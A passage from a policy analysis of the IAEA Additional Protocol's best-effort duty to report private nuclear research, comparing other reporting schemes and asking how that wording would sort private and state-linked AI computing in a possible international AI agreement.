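A government that makes no inquiry at all is in breach on either reading. The inquiry need not involve a questionnaire, and in a country with one university and no nuclear industry, a few telephone calls may be enough. If a government asked nobody and there turned out to be no private research to report, it could argue that it had no information to provide and so broke no duty. It could draw an analogy with the genocide case, in which the ICJ held that a state cannot be responsible for failing to prevent a genocide that never took place. But in Pulp Mills the Court treated duties to inform as separate from duties to prevent harm, and held that a state must answer for each. A government that wrote "Nothing to Declare" without checking would at least have made a formal statement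 it had no basis for.

If a company ignores the questionnaire, the state has to keep trying. It can send a reminder, telephone the director and check what other departments already hold, such as patent applications and export licences. It should also use any power it has to require an answer. If all this fails, it can declare what it has learned, perhaps only the company's address and field of work, and add a note, which the IAEA welcomes, saying that the company would not cooperate. The state has then complied on the narrow reading. It has also complied on the broad reading for now, but the case for a law becomes stronger if several companies refuse every year.

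A government breaches the obligation on either reading if it has the power to demand an answer but decides not to use it against a company it favours, for example because the owner is a friend of the president or the company is a large employer. Such a case resembles the ICJ's finding that Yugoslavia had the means to act and "manifestly refrained from using them". Under the Pulp Mills ruling, a state is also responsible if it fails to take all appropriate measures to enforce its own rules on a private operator. Reasonable effort allows an official to set priorities, such as pursuing an enrichment laboratory before a waste laboratory, but the official must base the choice on risk or cost. The company's trade secrets are a poor reason for silence, since the declaration need not reveal them.

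A government that asks its legislature for the necessary power and loses the vote is harder to judge. The ministers have tried, but the treaty binds the state as a whole. The conduct of any state organ counts as the state's own, a rule that the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) describes as a cornerstone of the law of state responsibility. A legislature is such an organ, so on the broad reading the state cannot blame its parliament. Still, one lost vote need not be a breach. Members may have thought the bill too sweeping and be willing to pass a narrower one, or voluntary reporting may be working well enough. The state's position gets worse if parliament rejects every version and companies keep refusing to report. On the narrow reading, the vote makes no difference as long as the government uses the powers it has.

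A state's constitution may bar the government from compelling an answer. A constitution is internal law, so Article 27 covers it. The genocide ruling offers little help, because the ICJ said that a state's legal position affects what it can do but mentioned only the limits set by international law. Even so, amending a constitution would hardly be a "reasonable" effort to learn about a few laboratories. The most defensible view is that the constitution rules out compulsion but the duty remains. The government must still ask for voluntary answers, search public sources and, if the constitution permits searches with a judge's approval, consider applying for that approval.

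Finally, suppose scientists at a private company publish a paper on enrichment research that the state has never declared. The omission alone does not prove a breach, because the company may have hidden the work until it published. If the paper came out a year before the state's declaration, in a journal that specialists read, the state should probably have found it. If it came out afterwards, the state's earlier search may have been adequate, but the state now knows about the project and has to report it.

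The government also cannot excuse a failure to report by saying that the Agency could have read the paper itself. Uruguay made a similar argument in Pulp Mills, saying that the mill companies had told the river commission about their plans. The ICJ held that information from companies or other non-governmental sources could not replace the state's own duty to inform. Uruguay's duty was not limited to reasonable efforts, but the reasoning should still apply, because both treaties require the state to report.

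### Proof of effort and the price of failing

The IAEA's form for declaring private research has no column for how the government searched for that research. Ruritania's entry of "No changes" would look the same whether officials had written to 400 laboratories that spring or a clerk had copied the line from a template. This omission matters more under a best-effort duty than under a firm one, because the Agency needs to know about the search as well as whether the declaration matches what it found.

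A verifying body could ask the government for:

- the list of companies and universities it contacted, and how it drew up the list
- the questions it asked, with the dates of letters and reminders
- the number of replies, and what it did about each refusal
- the public sources it searched, such as journals and patent records
- the legal powers it has to demand answers, and when it last used them

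These records would not reveal a laser design, but it is unclear whether the Agency has a right to see them. Article 2.c lets the Agency ask a state to clarify information it has already provided, which doesn't obviously include the letters a ministry sent while collecting that information. The Agency can also question whether a declaration is complete under Article 4.d's consultation process, and a sensible government would answer by showing its records. But the protocol does not expressly require a state to keep any. A new agreement could add that requirement in one sentence.

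The verifying body could also get some idea of how hard the state had looked by checking the declaration itself. Its analysts could pick a sample of private projects from journals and patents, without telling the state which ones, and count how many had been declared. If the state had declared 18 out of 20, the two omissions would look like honest misses, but if it had declared only three, it would need to explain the omissions. The test would reveal little about secret projects, since they wouldn't appear in journals or patents.

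The burden of proof could decide a close case. In Pulp Mills, the ICJ rejected one of Argentina's complaints because Argentina had not convincingly shown that Uruguay refused to coordinate with it. In the genocide case, the Court noted that Yugoslavia had not shown that it did anything. A state seems unlikely to lose merely because it is accused of making too little effort, but once there is evidence that it knew of a problem and had influence, it will need to show that it acted.

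Specific requests help create such evidence. The river commission asked Uruguay for information about one mill in October 2002 and again in April 2003. Uruguay sent only a public summary of the environmental assessment, which the commission considered inadequate. The commission asked twice more before Uruguay authorized the mill in October 2003. The ICJ listed these dates in its judgment when it found a breach. An Agency that suspected a state of not looking could likewise send it a series of precise written questions.

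If the Agency concluded that a state had broken Article 2.b, the breach would be the state's failure to look for the company's research, not the research itself, which may be legal. The original safeguards agreement supplies the remedies. As Rosenthal and colleagues explain, the Agency can request additional information and access when what it routinely receives is inadequate, and the state can take a disagreement to arbitration. The Board can call on the state to act without delay and can report non-compliance to the UN Security Council.

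The Board seems very unlikely to go that far over one undeclared laboratory. The state could add the missing entry, since the IAEA accepts corrections at any time. Refusing year after year to look for private enrichment research would be more serious, because the Agency could no longer treat the state's "Nothing to Declare" as evidence that there was none.

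## What lighter and firmer reporting duties have produced in practice

Governments have been carrying out Article 2.b since the late 1990s. In *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States*, Rockwood (2018) asked 20 of them and EURATOM, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority, how they had implemented their protocols. Some of the 20 countries had large nuclear industries and others had almost none.

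Most of these states looked for research in much the same way. Officials listed the institutions that might be doing research, contacted the people in charge, and sent an official letter explaining the protocol and asking for information. They queried unclear replies and followed up every year. To find the right people, various states searched databases of export licences, doctoral research and state-funded projects. Some briefed professional and industry societies, or interviewed retired officials and industry veterans.

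This routine shows roughly what governments consider a reasonable effort. It needs no spies or licensing system, and most of the work comes in the first year. Training can be cheap. One state taught about 160 people who handled small quantities of nuclear material, at an average of 2,500 euros a session.

When states named a particular declaration that gave them trouble, they named research most often. They complained mainly about Article 2.a.(i), the firm duty to report state-linked research. Several states had struggled to work out what universities should declare and who in a university should declare it. In one multinational project, it was unclear at first which governments had to report the work, and it turned out that all of them did. States described related problems with private research under Article 2.b.

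A firm duty to report research does not make that research easy to find. A ministry may be paying for a project without knowing that it counts as fuel-cycle research, because the grant went through a science council and the professor calls the work materials chemistry. Officials have to search in much the same way whether the duty is firm or best-effort.

These answers probably make the system look better than it is, because the states agreed to take part and described their own conduct. A government that had never written to any laboratory would have had little reason to volunteer.

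### The same instruction for public and private laboratories

Myanmar's declaration tables are a simple version of the questionnaire approach. Myanmar signed an Additional Protocol in September 2013 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2018, so the tables show how a government might ask for the information but provide no evidence of how well anyone answers.

The tables open with a checklist of ten items, each with a "yes" and a "no" box, and every "yes" leads to a short form. Item one, government research on the fuel cycle, has separate boxes for each of the seven technologies, while item ten, private research, has a single pair. An official with no nuclear training could hand out and collect the checklist.

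The simplicity can cause mistakes, because "government" and "private" do not quite match the protocol's categories. If a company studies a new reactor design with a state grant, the project belongs under item one, but the company's director might well tick item ten. The ministry could then leave the project out, since a state has no obligation to tell the Agency anything about private reactor research. Adding a question about whether any public body had paid for or authorized the work would catch most of these mistakes.

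The United Kingdom gives companies detailed guidance, backed by a statute. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Guidelines for the preparation and submission of declarations pursuant to article 2* (2025) reproduces the version of Article 2.b that the country negotiated as a nuclear-weapon state. This version covers private research only if it is for, in cooperation with or otherwise relevant to a state without nuclear weapons. Unlike the model, however, it does not exclude research that uses nuclear material.

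British companies can use a flowchart from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to work out whether to declare their research. A company checks whether it does research on the fuel cycle, whether the work has a link to a state without nuclear weapons, and whether the government funds, authorizes or controls it. If the government has no part in the work, and the subject is enrichment, reprocessing or the relevant kinds of waste, the flowchart leads to a box that reads "You must declare". ONR thus presents the declaration as mandatory, although the British government has promised the IAEA only a reasonable effort.

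Parliament passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act in 2000 to give the government the powers it needed, four years before the first British protocol took effect. This timing supports the broad reading of "reasonable effort" only weakly, because Britain also had firm duties to meet and would have wanted the powers anyway.

ONR also interprets state involvement broadly. It counts money from research councils and state-owned bodies, such as the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, as government funding, and it counts any relevant work on a licensed nuclear site as authorized. This leaves Article 2.b to cover mostly work that companies or universities fund from private sources and carry out away from nuclear sites, so the government has fewer projects to be uncertain about.

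The guidance can only help a company that reads it. ONR revised the document after comments from operators, who already deal with the regulator. A start-up that makes lasers and is starting to consider work with isotopes may never have heard of ONR. The letters that Rockwood's respondents sent out are better suited to reaching such a company, provided it is on the mailing list.

The United States chose to require reports from companies. In a 2008 draft of the *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities*, written for use with forms from the Commerce Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, research with government involvement and research without it have separate forms. A site doing either kind would have to report by 31 January each year, and a company official would sign to certify that the report was true and complete. If nothing had changed, the site could file a "No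 Changes Report" instead. The government expected about 129 respondents under the two agencies' rules to spend a total of 3,357 hours a year on reporting, or roughly 26 hours each. Those estimates cover every kind of protocol report, so private research would account for only part of the time.

In all three countries, a private laboratory gets much the same instruction as a government-funded one. A government that has only a best-effort duty to report private research under an international agreement can still impose a firm reporting duty on its private laboratories.

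### What reaches the Agency

Declarations are confidential, so outsiders cannot measure how complete they are. In Britain, ONR commits a criminal offence if it discloses the information outside the exceptions listed in the 2000 act. Nobody appears to have published even a count of declarations under Article 2.b. The Agency can count the private projects that states have reported, but has no list of those they missed.

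The nearest available figures are old and cover all protocol declarations together. In its report on safeguards in 2018, the IAEA (2019) counted 134 states with protocols in force. That year, 24 of them submitted no protocol declarations, and 17 of those had still not sent their first set. Another 22 states sent more than a fifth of their declarations over 40 days late. Together, these 46 states made up about a third of all states with a protocol, and the share had been above 30 percent in each of the previous five years. The problem persisted for nearly half of the states concerned.

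These states had a firm duty to send most of what they failed to send. Article 2.b can't explain the gap either, because a state with no private research must still write "Nothing to Declare".

The IAEA put much of the blame on weak national authorities. A quarter of states either had no safeguards authority or had no contact who responded, and in another quarter the authority did not respond satisfactorily to the Agency's requests. Some authorities lacked legal powers, money or technical skill, and some were not independent of the operators they supervised. Several states did too little to help resolve the Agency's questions, including whether their declarations were correct and complete.

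A missing declaration matters more for some states than for others. If a country has no reactor and no uranium, its declaration might have been only a few lines long. The figures do not distinguish such a country from one that has left out a busy research laboratory, so they are better evidence of weak administration than of concealment.

States can get outside help. The Agency trains officials, and VERTIC, a non-governmental group, visited Senegal and Ethiopia in 2014 to help with the protocol, according to its *Verification and Monitoring projects*. Senegal's protocol entered into force in 2017, while Ethiopia still had none at the end of 2018.

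A state's main incentive to report well is the "broader conclusion", the Agency's finding that all the nuclear material in the country has remained in peaceful use. To reach it, the Agency has to complete its evaluation of the state and find no sign of undeclared nuclear activities. It can then inspect declared facilities less intensively. Almost all the states in Rockwood's survey said Agency visits had become less frequent.

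According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the Agency has drawn this conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others with protocols in force. A state may lack the conclusion for reasons other than poor paperwork. Ukraine lacks it because the war keeps inspectors from verifying some of its material. The reward of fewer inspections matters most to countries with many facilities, and a country with none has few inspections to reduce, which may be one reason some governments never send their first declaration.

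The IAEA also gathers information itself. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes procedures under which staff periodically reassess what each state could achieve in enrichment, reactors and reprocessing. Staff also search trade data, satellite images and public sources, partly with machine learning. They have a fair chance of noticing enrichment research that a company publishes, whether or not the government has noticed it. But the declaration may be their only early warning if the company publishes nothing and buys nothing unusual.

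### Four other reporting schemes

Other schemes also depend on information about private facilities, and outsiders can see a little more of how well they have worked. The table compares them with the Additional Protocol.

| Scheme | Who reports | Strength of the duty | Response | If no report arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | Governments | Binding, but best-effort for private research | In 2018, 24 of 134 states sent nothing | Requests and offers of help; the state may miss the broader conclusion |
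| Chemical Weapons Convention | Governments, with data from companies | Binding on governments, and on companies through national law | Nearly all parties have made a first declaration; some yearly ones are late | Reminders to governments; national penalties for companies |
| Biological Weapons Convention returns | Governments | Political commitment | Under half of the parties in most years, and around half in the early 2020s | No penalty |
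| EU energy reporting | Data-centre operators, from 500 kilowatts | Binding through national law | Apparently a minority of the sites covered in the first round | Penalties set by each member state |
| US bill H.R. 9183 | Data-centre operators, above 50 megawatts | Would be binding | None, as it is not law | Corrective action, then a possible fine |

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires governments to declare civilian plants that could help to make them. Most of these plants belong to private companies. A government must declare any plant that handles more than a set quantity of certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of the declared plants. The convention also requires each party to adopt the measures it needs to carry out its duties, so it settles the question about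 new laws that Article 2.b leaves open.

Despite ample money and expertise, the United States broke a firm duty to properly declare its chemical industry because it had not yet required companies to report. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 and declared its own chemical weapons that year. Congress passed an implementing act in October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued regulations at the end of 1999. The industry declaration reached the OPCW in 2000, about three years late. By then, chemical plants in other countries were already receiving inspectors.

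The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have the formal power to restrict a member's rights if it fails to correct a breach. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 for using and concealing chemical weapons, but a government that submits its industry figures late can expect reminders and an offer of technical help.

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors or binding declarations, agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year as a confidence-building measure. The returns cover high-containment laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks of disease and, since the 1991 revision, vaccine factories. The vaccine form covers private factories as well as public ones, but only those making vaccines that the government has licensed for human use. An official can therefore start from a list the health regulator already holds, much as the nuclear negotiators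 relied on export licences.

Even with that help, fewer than half of the parties have sent a return in most years. Governments face no penalty for sending nothing and may gain little from sending a return, since no inspector checks it and submitting it doesn't lighten any inspection regime.

The two conventions cover related weapons and have many of the same parties, so the comparison is better than most. But the chemical convention's better returns could owe as much to its resources and trade rules as to its binding reporting duty. The OPCW has a large staff, an inspectorate and a budget, while a handful of officials support the biological convention. The chemical treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, which gave companies a commercial reason to want their governments to join.

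### Data centres that must report their energy use

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive places the reporting duty on firms themselves. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power must report each year on matters including their energy and water use. Centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The first reports to the EU's database were due in September 2024.

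The first round seems to have drawn reports from only a minority of the data centres it covered, probably in part because the scheme was new. Each government also had to put the directive into national law and set the penalties, and several were not ready by the first deadline. The first round shows that a legal duty on companies can produce few reports while nobody is enforcing it, though one poor year does not show that operators will keep ignoring the rule.

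American legislators have moved from proposing voluntary reporting to proposing mandatory reporting, and neither has been tried. A 2024 Senate bill would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop a reporting system for companies that chose to take part. It had no size threshold and no penalties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) contrasts this with H.R. 9183, a mandatory bill that Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in June 2026. H.R. 9183 drew new attention in November because Democrats will control the House from January, and Barragán sits on one of the committees that would consider it.

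H.R. 9183 would apply to any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses AI infrastructure and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts. The operator would report annually to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on the full range of environmental impacts, and the EPA would publish the reports without confidential business information.

If an operator failed to report, the EPA would first seek corrective action. Once a report was six months overdue, the agency could impose a penalty based on the size of the facility and the length of the delay. The bill doesn't specify the amount. It also authorizes no extra money, so the EPA would have to pursue missing reports with its existing budget. A company spending billions on a data centre might prefer a small fine to the embarrassment of publishing its water use.

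The voluntary system never came into being, so the change from voluntary to mandatory reporting shows what the sponsors expect of companies, not how companies behave. The new version is not close to becoming law. Even a milder data-centre bill, about who pays for grid upgrades, stalled in the Senate after the House passed it by 417 votes to 3 in September, Broadband Breakfast reports.

The American threshold is about a hundred times the European one. A higher threshold misses more activity, but it leaves a regulator with far fewer sites to find. A site drawing more than 50 megawatts is also hard to overlook, because the local utility and the neighbours know about it. If the bill passed and got a much better response than the European scheme, the higher threshold might explain more of the difference than the penalty does.

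### Counting states and counting companies

The response figures measure different things. Figures for the nuclear, chemical and biological schemes usually count the governments that have submitted something, even if a government has missed half of its companies. Figures for the European scheme count the data centres that have reported, as a share of the estimated total. An 80 percent rate under a treaty and a 40 percent rate under the European scheme could therefore reflect equally good reporting, or the treaty's reporting could be worse.

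Suppose ten countries each have ten private laboratories that should appear in a declaration. Nine governments submit declarations, each listing four laboratories. Participation is then 90 percent, but coverage, the share of relevant activity that the declarations report, is only 36 percent. A verifying body that publishes only the participation rate will make the system look healthy, and a government that wants to look cooperative can raise that rate by submitting a nearly empty form.

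Measuring coverage requires an independent estimate of what should have been declared. Analysts can base that estimate on electricity connections, planning permits and satellite images for data centres, and on production and trade statistics for chemical plants. Private enrichment research leaves much less to count, because a project may consist of three people and a computer.

This also limits how far the data-centre results apply to research. A data-centre operator can read its electricity use from a meter or a bill, and an inspector can check its report against the utility's records. A laboratory has to decide whether its work falls within a legal definition, then describe it without revealing trade secrets. If operators are slow to report a number they already have, research managers will probably be slower to report projects they have to interpret, unless a ministry keeps writing to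 them and can require an answer.

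## Which AI work would count as private

A government applying the nuclear rules to AI would have to sort projects by whether the state had a part in them before reporting them, because that would determine how strong its duty to report was. This sorting affects a small part of the declaration in nuclear research, but in AI it would determine which duty applied to most of the field.

### Companies own most of the computers

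Across the 500 systems studied in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of computing power rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent by early 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent, and the rest had mixed ownership. The largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22 percent of the computing power of the largest private one, xAI's Colossus.

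About 75 percent of the sample's computing power was in the United States in March 2025, and about 15 percent was in China. These two breakdowns overlap in unknown ways, so they don't show each country's private share.

The sample covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so companies' actual share may be more than 80 percent. Chinese owners have disclosed especially little since 2022, when they stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers.

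A newer estimate, in the research group Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), uses chip sales and company accounts to work out who owns the world's AI chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or machines they rented abroad. That figure isn't comparable with the 15 percent above, because it counts chips by their owner's nationality, not their location.

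Neither count uses a test like the nuclear one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* classes a system as private if a company owns it, and a state can own a company. The Chinese total doesn't separate state-owned buyers from private ones. Epoch AI also notes that projects backed by governments outside the United States made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although companies seem to own most of those projects. Under the nuclear wording, that backing could be enough to involve the state. The share that would count as private in a declaration is therefore probably smaller than the share companies own, and nobody seems to have measured it.

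Companies dominate research too. Universities produced about 65 percent of large-scale machine-learning models in 2012 and 10 percent in 2023, according to earlier work that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five American developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) were using computing power equal to about 6 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025. That is roughly 30 percent of the world total implied by Google's share. The estimate excludes Chinese laboratories.

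In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development and half to run its products. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments and a smaller part to final training runs. A declaration limited to final training runs would have missed most of OpenAI's research compute that year.

### Public money

If an AI agreement applied the wording of Article 2.a.(i) to both research and compute, a state would have a firm duty to report anything "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" it. The IAEA reads these words as covering any research in which the state is involved, whether for its own purposes or for someone else's. The negotiating committee's chairman had agreed to a still broader reading, research "linked in any way" to the state. That phrase is not in the treaty, but it supports applying the firm duty in doubtful cases.

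A research grant is the easiest case to classify. The nuclear text sets no minimum, so even partial government funding takes research out of the private category, as with Ruritania's reactor software. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, however, classifies a private system as mixed only if a government pays more than 25 percent. Without a threshold, a $50,000 grant towards a billion-dollar training run would change the whole run's category, but a threshold would let a government avoid the change by keeping its contribution just below it.

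Contracts are harder to classify, and the most workable test is whether the state pays for an identifiable piece of research or computing. A defence ministry pays for research when it commissions a new model, but for a service when it buys 10,000 subscriptions to an existing chatbot. Some of the subscription price will eventually support research, but the same is true of what any customer pays.

Subsidies are harder to classify. The consultancy Sinolytics lists Chinese subsidies that cover up to half of data centres' power bills. Electricity is a major running cost, so a state that pays half of it is arguably funding the computing. A tax allowance open to every manufacturer would be a much weaker link to the state. China is also bringing computing, electricity, water and other infrastructure into a single programme. *Six Networks* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists its funding sources as government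 bonds, policy banks, private investors and corporations. An official classifying one data centre in the programme would have to trace which of these paid for it. If policy-bank loans count as state funding, as money from state-owned bodies does under British nuclear guidance, the firm duty could cover a large part of the programme.

State shareholdings can involve funding, control or both. A government that buys newly issued shares gives the company money. If it buys existing shares from another investor, the company receives nothing, and the government's link to the research depends on what the shares let it decide.

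### Which permissions count

The committee's October 1996 draft said "authorized", and the final text says "specifically authorized". Rosenthal and colleagues describe the chairman's next revision of the clause as purely editorial, so "specifically" may only have spelled out what delegates already assumed. The delegates thought general rules such as industrial safety regulations gave governments too little control over private research, so it would be odd if permission under such rules made the research state-linked.

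On this reading, a building permit for a data centre does not count. It is specific to one site, but it does not authorise any particular computing, and the planning office would ask about noise, water and traffic whatever the building held.

A chip export licence is harder to classify. If the United States licenses the sale of 20,000 chips to a company in another country, it has specifically authorized the export but not whatever the buyer later trains, and the buyer's own government has authorized nothing. If the United States specified in the licence who may use the chips and for what, it would have approved a category of work abroad. It might then have to report that work itself, because the firm duty applies to state-linked research "carried out anywhere". In either case it would have the buyer's name on file, so negotiators could make reporting the sale a firm duty, as they did for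 nuclear equipment.

When a government approves a model before release, it specifically authorizes the release but not the research that produced the model. That research stays private because the developer has finished the main training run and perhaps hundreds of experiments by the time it applies for approval. If the law instead required approval before training, each approved run would become state-linked.

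A licensing law would therefore move work from the lighter duty to the firm one without changing who owned it or paid for it. This makes some sense, since a government that receives an application for every large run no longer has to search for those runs. But it also gives a government that prefers the lighter duty a reason to avoid licensing. Such a government could instead require developers only to notify it before a run, which would provide the same information without counting as permission.

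The borrowed wording would also put illegal training runs under the weaker reporting duty, even though these are the runs other governments would most want to hear about. If a developer trained a model without the licence it needed, the state would not have authorized the run, so the run would count as private and the state would owe only a reasonable effort to report it. Negotiators could avoid this by applying the stronger duty to work that the state "authorizes or requires to be authorized".

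Licensing whole sites raises a different problem. If a country licensed large data centres and treated all work inside them as authorized, as British guidance does for nuclear sites, the firm duty would cover every training run there, including runs by tenants unknown to the licensing office.

### State-owned companies, golden shares and party committees

The IAEA lists ownership as an example of state involvement, so a state-owned company's AI work falls under the firm duty even if the company behaves like any other business. China Telecom is one such company. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), it has built very large computing clusters in Shanghai and Beijing and released Xingchen, a language model with trillions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It also sells AI phones, cameras and cloud computers to the public.

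This category may grow. TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* relays a Bloomberg report of a draft plan to build AI data centres across China over five years. The plan would centre on China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned, and telecom operators would run most of the sites. Spending has already begun to shift. Yicai Global's *China’s Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* reports that one of the country's three biggest operators is putting more than 35 percent of its capital spending for the year into computing power.

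Under the plan, the same treaty text would bind the two leading AI powers unequally, which would give China an obvious reason to object. China would have to report the data centres its state companies ran, while the United States, for most of its data centres, would only have to make a reasonable effort to do so.

Private companies renting from a state-owned operator fall between private and state-linked. By analogy with Ruritania's privately funded laser study in a government laboratory, a start-up training a model on China Telecom's machines would be state-linked. But the Ruritanian laboratory seems to have done the study itself, whereas a cloud operator may supply machines and know little about what runs on them. The cluster clearly belongs on the firm list, but whether the tenant's research does too is arguable.

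A golden share is a small stake that gives a government special rights, such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. Whether it amounts to control should depend on those rights. A veto over the annual research budget gives the government a say in the company's research, but a veto over moving its headquarters abroad does not.

Communist Party committees inside private Chinese firms raise the same issue, though the party directs the state and is not formally the state itself. A committee that organizes political study sessions does not control research, but one whose approval the research plan needs probably does. Outsiders would struggle to tell which kind a firm had. Washington might argue that every firm with a committee was under state control, and Beijing might reply that American firms also follow their government's orders on exports and security. No company would be private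 if a government's general power over companies in its territory counted as control.

Data on military links is not enough to tell which AI work is private. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, found that at least 88 of 856 organizations involved in building China's AI data centres (about 10 percent) had documented ties to the military, the defence industry or bodies under US sanctions. This share is not an estimate of state control, because a private firm can appear on a sanctions list, and a state-owned telecom operator with no military business might not be among the 88.

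### The whole firm or one project

Work "carried out on behalf of" a state includes anything a company does under a government research contract. It would also include running a separate cloud for a ministry, if the agreement covered compute. Secret work counts too, so a classified model for an intelligence service would fall under the firm duty. States with such projects would want an exemption, and they could cite the precedent of the five recognized nuclear powers, which could choose how much of the protocol to accept.

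Suppose a private developer has one such contract. The state would have a firm duty to report the contracted project and a lighter duty to report the developer's other research, because the words "funded" and "on behalf of" in the nuclear text describe research activities, not the organizations that perform them. The IAEA likewise asks states to report by programme or project and to give the state's connection to each. Ownership or general control would instead link the state to everything the company does.

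The project rule is harder to apply in AI than in nuclear research, because so much of a developer's work depends on the same few models. For example, a ministry might contract a developer to adapt a general-purpose model for reading satellite photographs. The adaptation is plainly state-linked, but the developer trained the underlying model earlier with its own money, for all kinds of customers, and would have trained it without the contract. A government could reasonably leave that training run off the firm list. The run would belong on the list if the contract had paid for a larger run or the ministry had set requirements for it in advance.

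The better reading of the chairman's phrase "linked in any way" is that the link to the state must be one of the four in the text, with doubtful examples of those four falling under the firm duty. The phrase could support a broader answer, since the army's use of the model links both the model and the research that improves it to the state. But every large company pays taxes, follows regulations and probably has some public customer, so the broader reading would leave the lighter duty with almost nothing to cover, even though the committee deliberately wrote a separate clause for private research.

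It is harder to decide what to declare when public and private work share a cluster. A developer might use a twentieth of the cluster for contracted work one month and none of it the next. The state could declare the whole cluster as soon as any public work ran there, which would be simple but would let a small contract expose a company's entire capacity. Or it could declare only the chips used for the contract, which would depend on the developer's internal records. For cases like this, the IAEA recommends that states consult it before filing. An AI agreement between two governments would need its own body to handle such questions, perhaps a joint committee.

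### Chips in one country, owners in another

A state's duty to report private nuclear research covers only research within its own borders, which works well enough for a laboratory at a fixed location.

AI researchers often work in a different place from the computers they use, and another company often owns those computers. Epoch AI's records describe a plan for Oracle to lease a cluster in Abilene, Texas, and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. All three companies are American, so one government could question them all. But the same records include a campus in Abu Dhabi that an Emirati company, G42, would build and then operate with several American companies. Epoch AI labels the campus's ownership "Public/Private". The United Arab Emirates would have to report the campus because it is on Emirati territory. The United States would have to report a private American tenant's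 computing there only if the American government had funded, authorized, controlled or commissioned it.

When a company rents computing abroad, the host government can count the chips but may not know who is using them. The company's home government could ask it, but the nuclear wording does not require a state to report private work abroad. Epoch AI's ownership figures have a similar gap, since they do not classify offshore computing rented by Chinese companies as Chinese. An agreement could close the reporting gap by requiring states to make the same effort to report the computing their companies rent abroad as they make to report those companies' work at home. Both governments would then report some of the same machines, and the verifying body could compare their reports.

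### Six entries for one country

Halvia is an imaginary country that has joined an AI agreement with the borrowed wording. It has 320,000 AI chips on its territory. The National Computing Laboratory owns 20,000. Corvane, a developer listed on the stock exchange, owns 200,000 and uses 10,000 of them for a defence contract. A foreign company owns a data centre with the other 100,000. Halvia also has a start-up that rents 3,000 chips abroad, and a university group that studies training methods with charity funding and free use of the national laboratory's machines.

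| Work | Halvia's likely duty | What is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratory's cluster and research | Firm | Private customers' own projects on rented machines |
| Corvane's defence project | Firm | Whether it includes training the underlying model |
| Corvane's other work | Best-effort | Whether the contract brings in the whole firm |
| Foreign-owned data centre | Best-effort | Which government must ask the tenants about their work |
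| Start-up's research in Halvia | Best-effort | Whether a training run takes place where the staff are or where the chips are |
| University group | Probably firm | Whether free computing time counts as funding |

The foreign-owned data centre would stay on the lighter list even if its owner were another country's state telecom company, because the test is whether the declaring state is involved, and Halvia isn't. But the owner's home government would have a firm duty to report the company's work in Halvia, because state-linked work counts wherever it takes place.

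The start-up's staff write their code and plan their experiments in Halvia, so Halvia should try to report the research. The host country is responsible for reporting the chips. If Halvia gave the start-up a grant for its next model, the whole project would become state-linked, and Halvia would have a firm duty to report the training run abroad as well.

The university group is harder to classify because it doesn't have its own computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts universities as public owners, but the IAEA does not automatically treat a university as part of the state, and two of Ruritania's three private entries are university projects. The charity's money supports applying the lighter duty. However, the group also gets free time on a state machine, which it would otherwise have had to pay for, and under the chairman's reading that link is probably enough for the heavier duty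 to apply.

If Halvia treats only the contracted project as Corvane's state-linked work, its firm duty covers 30,000 of the 320,000 chips, or about 9 percent. If the contract makes all of Corvane's work state-linked, the duty covers 220,000 chips, or 69 percent.

Suppose Halvia's parliament requires a licence for every training run on more than 50,000 chips, and Corvane gets one for a run on 120,000 of the chips it had been using for private work. Even on the narrower reading, the firm duty then covers 150,000 chips, or 47 percent, until the run ends and the 120,000 go back to the lighter list. A declaration describing a single day could miss the run, so Halvia's annual report would have to cover the whole year, as the IAEA's updates do.

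## Whether AI declarations could rest on the lighter duty

A government could make a reasonable case for using Article 2.b as a model for AI. It could argue that it has little authority over private research, that a softer promise is easier to ratify and keep, that companies have secrets and legal rights that deserve protection, and that other sources will probably reveal what it misses. Each of these claims had some force in 1997, when the lighter duty covered a small part of nuclear research. In AI, they would have to justify applying the lighter duty to much more of the field, because companies own most of the computers.

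### Authority a government could acquire

Plenty of governments would start with as little authority over AI developers as they had over private nuclear laboratories in the 1990s.

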